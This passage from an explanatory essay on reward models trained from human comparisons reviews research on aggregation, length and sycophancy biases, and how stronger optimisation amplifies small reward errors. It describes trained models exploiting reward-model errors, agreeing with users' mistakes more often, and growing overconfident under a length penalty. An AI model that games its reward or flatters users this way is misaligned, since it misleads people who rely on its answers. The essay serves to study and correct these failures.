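*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how much average value they can lose in the worst case. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, each user makes one comparison, and users are consistent enough to choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3 percent of the time. Then no method can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the best possible average. Nash learning, a training method that approximates the maximal lottery, achieves that guarantee. The ordinary method's guarantee is at best about half as good when users are very consistent, and it can be exponentially worse when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. These worst-case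 guarantees don't determine which method will do better for a given population. In the college example, the ordinary method's choice has 74 percent of the best average value, and the lottery's has 69 percent.

A simpler change is to keep a single score but fit it differently. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) fits the scores based on how often they rank the chosen answer first, ignoring the margin. In tests with simulated users modelled on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The method's guarantee assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average.

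The change may not help when the spread of preferences is lopsided. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70 percent slightly prefer one answer and 30 percent strongly prefer another. The ordinary method scores the first answer higher no matter how strongly the minority objects. The sign estimator would do the same, because a little over half of the choices still go to the first answer.

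They also show that, when differences between answers are normally distributed, the ordinary method gives people with strong, consistent preferences less influence than the strength of those preferences warrants. This is compatible with the earlier finding that consistent readers dominate a pooled weight, because a consistent reader pulls the average further than an erratic one, but less than in proportion to the size of their fitted weights. That is too little influence if the reader is consistent because they care more, but it can still be too much if they are consistent because they always pick the longer answer.

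Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should output a range of values for each answer, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to 25 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training. One version of the new model did so for 32 percent when the researchers used the middle of its range, and for 13 percent when they used the first percentile. With the first percentile, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

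Such caution is appropriate for harmful answers, which some people should be able to veto, but not for the Pell Grant answer. Most students value that answer at 1 or 2 and a few value it at 10, so a rule that ranks answers by the low end of their range of values would put it last.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

Suppose readers value accuracy, with a weight of 1, and like a little extra length but not a lot. Measure length in standard deviations above the original model's average. Its true value is

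0.1 × length − 0.05 × length²

The best-fitting weight on length is 0.1 for the original answers, whose lengths follow a bell curve. This weight is wrong by at most 0.05 for answers within one standard deviation of the average length. An error of that size would shift a 50% chance of being chosen by about one percentage point, which few developers would notice.

Now use the score in penalised training. Accuracy soon reaches a ceiling, because an answer can't be more than completely right, but length has no ceiling. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(0.1 × length / c) moves the whole curve up by 0.1/c standard deviations:

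| Penalty coefficient | Average length after training | Score for that length | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at one standard deviation and then falls. In the last row, the extra length would raise the score enough to offset a loss of almost half a unit of accuracy, even though both changes would make the answer worse for readers. The original comparisons contain almost no answers five standard deviations longer than average, so testing the reward model on more comparisons like these would not reveal the problem.

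An error about a yes-or-no feature grows in the same way. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 too high relative to a correction that is otherwise just as good. Training raises the rate of agreement to 55 percent with a coefficient of 1 and to 88 percent with a coefficient of 0.1.

### Measurements in recent reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for this error in public reward models. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers on those prompts, agreement with the mistake became more common as the number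 of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, picking from more candidates made the model more truthful.

One proposal is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training could exploit the detector's errors.

Correcting one feature can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a recent public reward model and an added penalty for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left both trivia accuracy and confidence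 where they had started, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

They argue that a length penalty pushes the model towards overconfidence because hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to work out the facts, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model didn't favour confidence.

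Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that removes the part of each score that length predicts. Across five reward models, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the corrected scores from all four of the newest models tended to be higher for shorter answers, and in three of them length mattered more than before the correction. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

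Reward models improve slowly as they are trained on more comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human preferences to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward they reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40 percent.

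Their theory also implies that ten times as many relevant comparisons justify at most about ten times as many candidate answers. Optimising harder than that risks choosing answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. The pattern held when the labels were noisy enough that about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones, which fits Wu's finding that random reversals do limited damage to accuracy.

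These limits apply to learning from a labeller whose choices define the true reward. Human annotators who skim or trust a confident tone can choose wrongly, and training on more of their comparisons would make the reward model reproduce those mistakes more closely.

### Where comparisons are good enough

Comparisons are still a reasonable choice for developers. They are cheap to collect, since visitors to Chatbot Arena provide them for free, and annotators don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the rankings from the experts' comparisons scored 0.795 and those from their ratings scored 0.697. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

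Comparisons can't show whether the best painting is good or merely better than the rest, so Zhao and colleagues set the scale with ratings that the experts agreed on, though agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are accurate. The comparisons also took 45,900 judgements, while the ratings took only 3,750.

The best argument for comparisons is that many differences in quality are large. Suppose a cue unfairly adds 0.5 to the perceived quality of the worse of two answers. If the better answer is truly better by 0.3, most annotators will choose the worse one. If it is better by 3, they will choose the better one 92 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs will reliably rank a helpful answer above a useless one, even if its implicit weights on length and tone are wrong.

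Developers can rely on the order of two scores when the gap in quality is larger than any gap a cue could produce, annotators were able to check what made one answer better, and the new answers resemble the ones they compared. If the scores are meant to represent a whole population, people also need to disagree about as widely over one answer as over another. Training with a penalty further requires annotators' choices to be about equally noisy across topics. Developers can check this noise by having several annotators judge the same pairs in each topic, along with pairs whose difference in quality experts have already established.

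When a reward model will be optimised against more heavily, good results on a fixed set of answers aren't enough. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works and one that moves the error to another feature can produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models or select from their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Judges should have the time and means to check the answers, or the test will repeat the annotators' mistakes.
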